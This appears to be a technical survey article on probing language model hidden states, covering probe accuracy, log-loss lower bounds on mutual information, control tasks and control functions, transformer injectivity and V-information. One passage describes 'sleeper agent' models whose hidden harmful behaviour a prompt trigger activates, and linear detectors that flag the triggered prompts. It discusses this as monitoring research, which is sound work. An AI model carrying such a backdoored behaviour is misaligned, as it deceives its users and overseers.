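# Measuring what can be decoded from a language model's hidden states: probes as lower bounds on internal information

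## Hidden states, probes and the measurement of information

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read some fact from the internal activations of a neural network while the network stays frozen. In work on language models, the fact may be the part of speech of a word in the prompt, the answer the model is about to give, or something it will write a hundred words later. Researchers usually report how often the probe is right and take a high score as a sign that the activations hold the information. The score also depends on the probe, and a different probe on the same activations can do much better or much worse. Most of the theory of probing is about what can be concluded from the score about the activations alone, and understanding it requires some terms from language model architecture and information theory.

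### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

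$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The attention term brings in information from other token positions. The second term (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small nonlinear network) transforms the vector at each position by itself. The vector $h_\ell^t$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ is the hidden state. Many papers call the running sum the residual stream. In a model that writes from left to right, the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$.

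After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so information from an early layer can persist to the final layer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) point out in *Encoded Early, Used Late* that a feature can stay readable in later layers that don't use it.

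### Training and testing a probe

The experimenter collects texts with known labels, runs the frozen model on each one, stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and fits a predictor from the stored vectors to the labels. For a linear probe the predictor is

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the raw result into probabilities. Other probes put one or more nonlinear layers in between. All the predictors that training could have picked, for example all linear ones, form the probe class. The one it did pick is the fitted probe.

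A probe's score on its training examples is of little use, because the probe may fit them even if their labels are random. A linear probe for a yes-or-no target on a hidden state of 768 numbers has 769 adjustable values, enough to fit any labelling of 769 examples if their vectors are affinely independent. Experimenters therefore hold some examples back. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses a typical arrangement. It takes one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from each of the 12 layers of a frozen encoder, trains a separate probe for every layer and task, and splits the data into 70 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. In a split like this, experimenters use the training part to set the probe's weights, the validation part to make choices such as when to stop training, and the test part, which they use for neither, to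 estimate how well the probe does on new examples.

The training and test sets also have to be free of closely related examples. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, trained linear probes on three models that take an image and a question as input. Each image appeared with several questions and in several noisy versions. They split the data 80/10/10 by image, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising a picture from its training set.

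Most of their probes predicted a property of the input. When the question was whether the image contained a blue sphere, probes could also decode the sphere's size and material from the hidden states with near-ceiling accuracy, although the question mentioned neither. The correct answer to a question also counts as a property of the input, because the prompt determines it regardless of what the model writes.

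A probe can also predict the token the model is about to produce, whether or not that token is correct. The labels then come from the model's own behaviour. A good score at the last layer is expected, because the model computes its logits from that hidden state, so the more interesting result is how many layers earlier a probe can decode the token.

To probe for a later output, the experimenter lets the model continue writing, records the text, and pairs it with an earlier hidden state. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this with later events in a story, and warns that a probe's success has two possible explanations. The hidden state may anticipate the event, or it may hold information that is useful for the current prediction and also happens to predict the event. For example, a hidden state that encodes a storm at sea helps predict the next word, and it would also predict a shipwreck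 two pages later even if nothing in the model anticipated one.

### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Counting right answers is a poor way to measure information. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explains why with a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and corrupts one in a hundred. Subtracting the errors would give a rate of 990 bits a second. But the same method would give 500 for a line of pure noise, which carries no information, because half of its symbols would be right by chance.

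Shannon measured uncertainty instead. The entropy of a target $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and someone who always guesses heads is right 95 per cent of the time without looking at it. A probe for a rare property can likewise reach high accuracy by always predicting that the property is absent.

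Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, and mutual information is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduced it:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y \mid x), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Let $Y$ be a fair coin and $X$ a copy of it that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Then $H(Y \mid X)$ is 0.081 bits and the mutual information is 0.919 bits, so Shannon's line, which sends 1,000 symbols a second, carries 919 bits a second. If $X$ is pure noise, the mutual information is zero. Some papers use natural logarithms and report information in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

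These formulas use the true probabilities. A probe has only its own, $q$, and the measure of how well they serve is cross-entropy, which machine-learning papers also call log loss:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y).$$

In practice one averages $-\log_2 q$ of the correct label over the held-out examples. Suppose someone sees the noisy copy of the coin and always gives 90 per cent to the side it shows, when 99 per cent would be right. The log loss is 0.184 bits, which is 0.103 more than the 0.081 that the noise makes unavoidable. That excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the announced ones,

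$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Overconfidence also increases log loss. A predictor that assigns a probability of 99.99 per cent to a side that comes up 99 per cent of the time has a log loss of 0.133 bits. All these predictors have the same accuracy, 99 per cent, because they predict the same side every time.

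Mutual information is a divergence of this kind, between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. For the coin and its copy, each matching pair has probability 0.495 and each mismatched pair has probability 0.005. Under independence, every pair would have probability 0.25. The formula again gives 0.919 bits.

When $X$ is the hidden state $h$, the mutual information $I(h;Y)$ is the information about the label $Y$ that a reader could gain from $h$ if they knew the exact probability of every label given every possible vector. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that training a probe can be seen as an attempt to estimate this quantity. A real probe's probabilities diverge from the exact ones by an amount that nobody can observe directly, so its log loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual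 information.

### The supremum of a set of probe scores

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If a class contains three probes with accuracies of 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83, the supremum is 0.83, which is also the maximum. The distinction matters for infinite classes, which may have no best probe and therefore no maximum.

Suppose a hidden state consists of a single number $h$, which is $+1$ when a fair coin shows heads and $-1$ when it shows tails. A linear probe with weight $w$ gives heads the probability $1/(1+e^{-wh})$. With $w=1$, the probe reduces the log loss from 1 bit to 0.452 bits, a gain of 0.548 bits. The gain is 0.990 bits at $w=5$ and 0.99993 bits at $w=10$. It always increases with $w$ but never reaches 1 bit, so the set of gains has a supremum of 1 bit but no maximum.

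The decodability of a hidden state, for a stated probe class, is the supremum of the true scores that probes in the class can achieve. Training returns one probe from the class, so its true score cannot exceed this supremum, though the held-out estimate of that score may be higher if the test examples happen to be easy. V-information, introduced in 2020, defines information itself in terms of a supremum over a class.

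### Present, readable, used

Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model and the data that trained the probe. A constructed example shows how much the choice of probe alone can change the score. Let the hidden state consist of two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ by an independent fair coin flip, and let the target be whether they have the same sign. The two numbers determine the target, so the mutual information is one bit. No linear probe classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, and under log loss the best linear probe assigns a probability of 50 per cent every time, a gain of zero. A probe with one small nonlinear layer can get arbitrarily close to the full bit.

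Information about a target is *present* in a hidden state if the mutual information between the two is above zero. It is *readable* by a class of probes if some probe in the class predicts the target better from the hidden state than any probe in the class could without it. Readable information must be present, but information can be present without being readable by a given class, so Barez and colleagues list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from a low probe score.

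A probe does not test whether the model *uses* the information, which depends on the model's later computation. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on trials where the model had given a wrong answer. In one condition, the probe recovered the correct answer 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. This is good evidence that the information was readable on those trials, but weaker evidence of where the model failed to use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that always picks class zero even though its second logit determines the right class exactly.

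To test for use, one has to change the hidden state and watch what follows. Okamoto and Sarti did so with Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model that played both sides in 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never stated it. A linear probe for the partner's level reached an accuracy of 0.79 at layer 8, where chance is 0.25 and a baseline on surface features of the text got 0.32. By layer 40 it was near chance. The authors then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise, added the difference between their hidden states to one of the two at layer $L$, let the model run on, and recorded how far a probe's confidence $p$ at the last layer moved towards the other dialogue:

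$$E(L) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{patched}} - p_{\mathrm{target}}}{p_{\mathrm{source}} - p_{\mathrm{target}}}.$$

At layer 8, where the expertise was easiest to read, the effect was 0.01. At layer 36 it was 0.86.

Some of that rise probably comes from the design. A difference added near the last layer has fewer layers in which to fade, and the readout is itself a probe, at a depth where probes for partner expertise had little success. The result at layer 8 looks more reliable because a cruder check is consistent with it: late patches changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. These results come from one model and a small corpus that it generated.

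Other experiments remove information instead of adding it. If $w$ is the direction along which a linear probe reads a yes-or-no property, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

and checks whether the model's performance drops. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) ran ablations of probe directions in recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Linear probes could read many task variables from the activations, yet ablating the directions they had found did little, or about as much as a random control. Earlier results point both ways. Belinkov recounts that Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states and improved its results on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, whereas Elazar and colleagues in 2021 found that high probe accuracy need not go with a large loss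 after removal.

However, a null result of this kind is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path, so unchanged performance does not prove that the model wasn't using what was removed. Removal can also be incomplete, or remove other information along with the target.

The third claim hardly matters for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A simple linear detector on the hidden states scored the triggered prompt higher than the ordinary one in over 99 per cent of pairs. Such a detector only requires that the information be readable, and would work just as well if the direction it reads played no part in producing the behaviour.

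## From probe accuracy to a lower bound on mutual information, 2016 to 2020

Early probing papers reported accuracy or error rate. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of a frozen image-recognition network to predict the class of the picture. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Fitting a linear probe by log loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

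On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images was 99 per cent at the raw pixels, 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last. It fell at almost every block in between. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Those layers had learned nothing about digits, so a low error at a layer does not by itself show that training put the information there.

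### High scores from untrained encoders

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found the same effect with language. Zhang and Bowman compared several trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time, with one that kept its random initial weights. Their probes, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted either a word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe its grammatical role in detail. With probes trained on all the labelled sentences, about 50,000, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags. With 1 per cent of the sentences, it fell below every trained network and below a baseline that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag.

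Zhang and Bowman suspected that a large training set lets a probe memorise which tags go with which configurations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones. So a random network can preserve the words of a sentence quite well, and a probe with enough examples can work out the grammar itself. *No Training Required* (2019) reported a similar result for sentence vectors, with well-known trained encoders gaining "surprisingly little" over random ones.

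### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed using control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task keeps the original texts and set of possible labels but assigns the labels randomly to words. They used newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags and hidden states from ELMo, a recurrent language model. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one tag at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it has that tag in every sentence of both the training and test sets.

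Fixing the tag for each word is what makes the test informative. With a fresh random label at each occurrence, no probe could do better than chance on held-out text, however well it memorised. With fixed labels, a probe can succeed by recognising the word and recalling its arbitrary tag, so the ceiling is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

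$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Their results for parts of speech, in percentage points, include the following.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
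| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe also predicts 92.8 per cent of the arbitrary control labels correctly. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may come from its capacity alone. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, lowered the probe's selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels) to 4.1 at a typical setting. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large nonlinear probe scored 92.3 on the real labels and 93.0 on the control labels, a selectivity of −0.7.

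Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on its first but clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes rely on word identity, which is harder to decode from the second layer. By the same reasoning, the second layer's accuracy is more informative than the untrained network's nearly equal accuracy.

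This explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that only the probe can learn a control task. The arbitrary label depends on the word, and the hidden state encodes the word's identity, so control accuracy also depends on the hidden state. This problem appeared in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questioned the assumption that a random label cannot be encoded in the hidden state.

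Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that position couldn't help tell those states apart. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a score where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

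### From log loss to a lower bound

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(h;Y)$ between the hidden state $h$ and the target $Y$, and asked what they could infer about it from a probe's log loss.

Take any fixed probe, which gives label $y$ the probability $q(y\mid h)$, and let $p(y\mid h)$ be the true probability. The probe's expected log loss is

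$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\left[-\log_2 q(y\mid h)\right].$$

At any one hidden state this is a cross-entropy, so it splits into the entropy of the true label probabilities and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probe's. Averaging over all hidden states then gives the conditional entropy plus the average divergence:

$$L(q) = H(Y\mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\right].$$

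Subtracting both sides from the target's entropy $H(Y)$, and using $I(h;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid h)$, gives

$$H(Y) - L(q) = I(h;Y) - \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\right] \le I(h;Y).$$

The inequality holds because the divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal only if the probe gives the true probabilities at almost every hidden state. The bound is valid for a probe of any size or architecture, however it was trained. A bad probe gives a weak bound, and one worse than guessing gives a negative bound, which is valid but uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

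The bound predates probing. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces it to Barber and Agakov (2003), and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) also gives the gap between the bound and the mutual information as the expected divergence. Computing the bound requires values for $H(Y)$ and the expected loss. For part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(Y)$ from the tag frequencies in their corpora. Experimenters estimate the expected loss by averaging over held-out examples, which introduces sampling error.

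Three things can separate the fitted probe $\hat q$ from the true probabilities. Write $L_V$ for the lowest expected loss that the probe class $V$ can reach or approach, and $q_n$ for the member of the class with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples, assuming that there is one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat q)\right] = \big[L_V - H(Y\mid h)\big] + \big[L(q_n) - L_V\big] + \big[L(\hat q) - L(q_n)\big].$$

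The difference $L_V - H(Y\mid h)$ is the extra loss from using a class of probes that is too small, and more data cannot reduce it. It was one bit for the linear probes in the previous section that had to tell whether two numbers had the same sign. The difference $L(q_n)-L_V$ is the extra loss from having too few examples. Zhang and Bowman increased it by cutting the training set to 1 per cent while keeping the same hidden states and type of probe, and the increase was largest for the untrained network.

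The remaining difference, $L(\hat q)-L(q_n)$, comes from imperfect optimisation, when training returns a probe other than the one that best fits the examples. It can be negative, because stopping training early often produces a probe that does better on new text than the best-fitting one. The sum of the three differences is never negative, but one probe's score is not enough to measure each of them.

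### A worked example, and Fano's inequality

Suppose the target is a fair bit, so that $H(Y)=1$, and a probe assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every example. Its log loss is $-\log_2 0.8 = 0.322$ bits, which gives a lower bound of $1-0.322=0.678$ bits on the mutual information. But the probe always ranks the right answer first, so its accuracy is 100 per cent and the hidden state must determine the bit completely. The true mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and the bound is 0.322 bits too low because the probe assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 instead of 1.

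Another probe is right on 80 per cent of examples and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its log loss is

$$0.8\times(-\log_2 0.99) + 0.2\times(-\log_2 0.01) = 0.012 + 1.329 = 1.340 \text{ bits},$$

so the bound is −0.34 bits. Yet a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time on a fair bit must be getting information from somewhere.

Fano's inequality recovers some of it from the accuracy. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest, and arguably still the most versatile and widespread, of the information-theoretic tools for proving what no algorithm can do. Suppose that a predictor chooses among $K$ labels and errs with probability $\varepsilon$. Someone who has its prediction can find the true label by asking whether the prediction is right and, if it is not, which of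 the other $K-1$ labels is. The answer about correctness is worth at most the entropy of a coin with bias $\varepsilon$, and the follow-up, needed only in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Hence

$$H(Y\mid h) \le H_2(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log_2(K-1), \qquad H_2(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon),$$

and the mutual information is at least $H(Y)$ minus the right-hand side. For the fair bit $K=2$, so the follow-up question disappears, and an accuracy of 80 per cent guarantees at least $1-H_2(0.2)=0.278$ bits. The overconfident probe would have certified the same amount if it had claimed 80 per cent confidence instead of 99. For Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, with 45 tags and an error rate of 2.8 per cent, Fano's inequality puts the remaining uncertainty about the tag at no more than 0.34 bits, taking the measured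 accuracy at face value.

A probe's accuracy does not determine the mutual information between the hidden state and the property being probed. Suppose a hidden state reveals a fair bit in 60 per cent of cases and is blank in the rest. The best predictor guesses when the state is blank, so it is right 80 per cent of the time, and the mutual information is 0.6 bits. A state that gives the wrong bit 20 per cent of the time and the right bit otherwise allows the same accuracy, but the mutual information is only 0.278 bits. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) gives a formula for the range of mutual information estimates possible at a given accuracy. By this formula, a probe for a fair bit that has 80 per cent accuracy and never assigns a probability below 1 per cent may yield an estimate anywhere between −1.13 and 0.8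 bits.

### The best available probe, and control functions

For a given hidden state and target, $I(h;Y)$ is fixed, so a better probe can only reduce the divergence. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, as measured by log loss, regardless of its size, although the field usually advised keeping probes simple. They also rejected the distinction between a hidden state that encodes the structure and a probe that has merely learned the task, because a probe cannot learn to predict labels on new examples from hidden states that hold no information about them.

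They also objected to control tasks. A control task gives every word a single tag, which removes ambiguity from the language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in a control task. A lookup table with no trained parameters then solves the task about as well as anything can. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although remembering individual words is part of knowing a language.

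Hewitt and Liang observed that their nonlinear probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plural ones, and that their linear probe did so less often. They concluded that the nonlinear probe was combining features on its own and so giving a less faithful picture of the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe made fewer mistakes overall, and that the remedy for its errors was a better probe. Both interpretations are reasonable, but only the second concerns mutual information.

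Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and built it from the data-processing inequality. For any function $c$ of the hidden state,

$$I(h;Y) \ge I(c(h);Y),$$

because anyone who has $h$ can compute $c(h)$, whereas $c$ may throw something away. They call $c$ a control function. Theirs keeps only the identity of the word at the current position and represents it by a vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain is what the full hidden state adds:

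$$G = I(h;Y) - I(c(h);Y) = H(Y\mid c(h)) - H(Y\mid h) \ge 0.$$

To estimate the gain, they trained one probe on the hidden states and another on the word vectors, then took the difference between their log losses. The hidden states came from multilingual BERT, a transformer that takes in a whole sentence at once. The main word vectors came from fastText, an earlier method that gives each word one vector. For every estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They did this in eleven languages for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The table gives some of their results in bits, with the gain also as a share of the target's entropy.

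| Target and language | Entropy | Log loss, BERT | Log loss, fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

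In English, the probe on BERT gives a lower bound of $3.61-0.23=3.38$ bits on the information BERT's hidden states carry about a part-of-speech tag, out of a possible 3.61. But most of that was available from the word alone. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, with the largest gain in Korean. On dependency labels, which depend more on context, BERT beat fastText in every language, by at most 12.2 per cent.

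The negative gains cannot be true values, since $G$ is never below zero. If $D_h$ is the expected divergence of the probe on hidden states and $D_c$ that of the probe on word vectors, the estimate equals

$$\hat G = G + D_c - D_h.$$

For Turkish, the probe on BERT therefore fell short by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText, apart from sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The positive gains contain the same two errors, in unknown amounts, so they may be too high or too low. Each loss in the table gives a lower bound on one mutual information, but the difference between two losses does not give a bound on the difference in mutual information.

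### Control tasks and control functions compared

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question. They rearranged the same identity as

$$L(q) = H(Y) - I(h;Y) + \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

and pointed out that a low loss can come from a hidden state with much information or from a probe with a small divergence. This matters when one compares hidden states, say from two layers. The layer with the lower loss may hold more about the target, or it may only suit the probe better. It does not weaken the lower bound, since even a perfect probe cannot push its loss below $H(Y\mid h)$.

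They also argued that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent. If one measures selectivity in log loss instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of information is again a difference of two divergences, one for the real task and one for the control, plus a constant. They found that when the control is perfectly random, selectivity and gain differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

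That last step relies on an independence assumption that neither original method meets. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the hidden state, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which can be identified from the hidden state. Zhu and Rudzicz also assume that the control function's output is independent of the target, but Pimentel and colleagues' control function keeps the word, which in English is enough to cut the uncertainty about its part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39 or less. In Hewitt and Liang's version, the control divergence measures how badly a probe memorises arbitrary labels, which varies greatly between a linear probe and a large nonlinear one.

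The experiments by Zhu and Rudzicz show less agreement between selectivity and gain than their summary suggests. They used both criteria to rank probes for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, across more than 10,000 training settings. The two criteria supported some of the same rules of thumb, for example that very early stopping hurts and a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) helps. But the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because switching from accuracy to log loss within a single criterion gave correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. A more natural reading is that the ranking of probes is sensitive both to the criterion and to whether it uses accuracy or log loss.

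### The data-processing objection

The inequality behind control functions also applies to the step from text to hidden state. A language model computes $h$ from the text $x$ that it has received so far and from nothing else, once its weights are fixed. Therefore

$$I(h;Y) \le I(x;Y).$$

A hidden state cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. This is true of any target, including a response the model has not yet written.

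If the map from text to hidden state is also invertible, meaning that no two texts share a hidden state, then $x$ is a function of $h$, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this is true of BERT. They reasoned that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences sharing a vector would be infinitely unlikely. Under this assumption, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and we know this without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, by their own definition of probing, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical". Even their gain, if the probes were perfect, would measure how much the sentence helps in tagging a word whose identity is already known, which is a fact about the language rather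 than about BERT.

Uniqueness was only an assumption in 2020. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of it for the hidden state at the last token in transformers that write from left to right. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last hidden states is a function of the model's weights. With the usual smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting. To show that the hidden states differ for almost all weights, it is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights where they differ. If the prompts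 differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's vector through unchanged. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, so the same result holds for all pairs together.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of two prompts colliding is still zero after any finite number of gradient steps. Prompts collide only on a set of weights with zero volume, and a gradient step cannot move a region with positive volume into such a set. The theorem requires random initial weights from a continuous distribution, step sizes between 0 and 1, and analytic activation functions. One can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector.

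They then searched for collisions in six models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found none at any layer. For two of the models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and tried every possible next token after each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between hidden states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, both above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

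The proof doesn't account for the limited precision with which real computers store numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. The theorem therefore seems to be a good description of models as people usually run them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to next-token probabilities, which would make those probabilities unique to each prompt too.

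Nikolaou and colleagues also gave an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then fixes that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovery from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also takes it as settled that a single correct answer exists and treats computing it as the difficulty. The theorem has consequences for privacy, and Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, calls a stored activation a "functionally lossless record" of the user's input.

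Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure never means that information about the input is missing. This is correct for mutual information, but it also makes mutual information a poor measure for comparing models or layers. Their theorem covers random initial weights, so an untrained transformer holds as much information about every label as a trained one. Any difference between the two models' probe scores must then come from the divergence term, which reflects how well the probes can use that information.

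Choi and colleagues used a linear probe to put a lower bound on how much information each layer of a 24-layer speech model holds about which word was spoken. The bound was highest in the middle layers and lower near the end, although by the data-processing inequality the true amount can never rise from one layer to the next. When they retrained all the later layers together with the linear one, in effect using a much larger probe, the estimate was higher at every layer where the two methods differed. The early layers also held the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

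Alain and Bengio illustrated the problem in 2016 with a small picture of a lion next to a page of hexadecimal code for a lion image. They noted that the code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person who had to run away. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tried to capture this difference through description length, which also counts the effort of learning to predict the labels. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction rigorously. They knew of only one possible attempt, a paper that Xu and colleagues published the same year.

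## Information defined as a supremum over a class of probes, 2020

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with encrypted messages from an opponent. In Shannon's terms, the messages hold a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore defined information relative to a class of predictors $V$, as how much the class's best predictions improve when the input is available. They named this predictive V-information, and later papers often call it V-usable information. In probing, the input is the hidden state $h$ and $V$ is the probe class.

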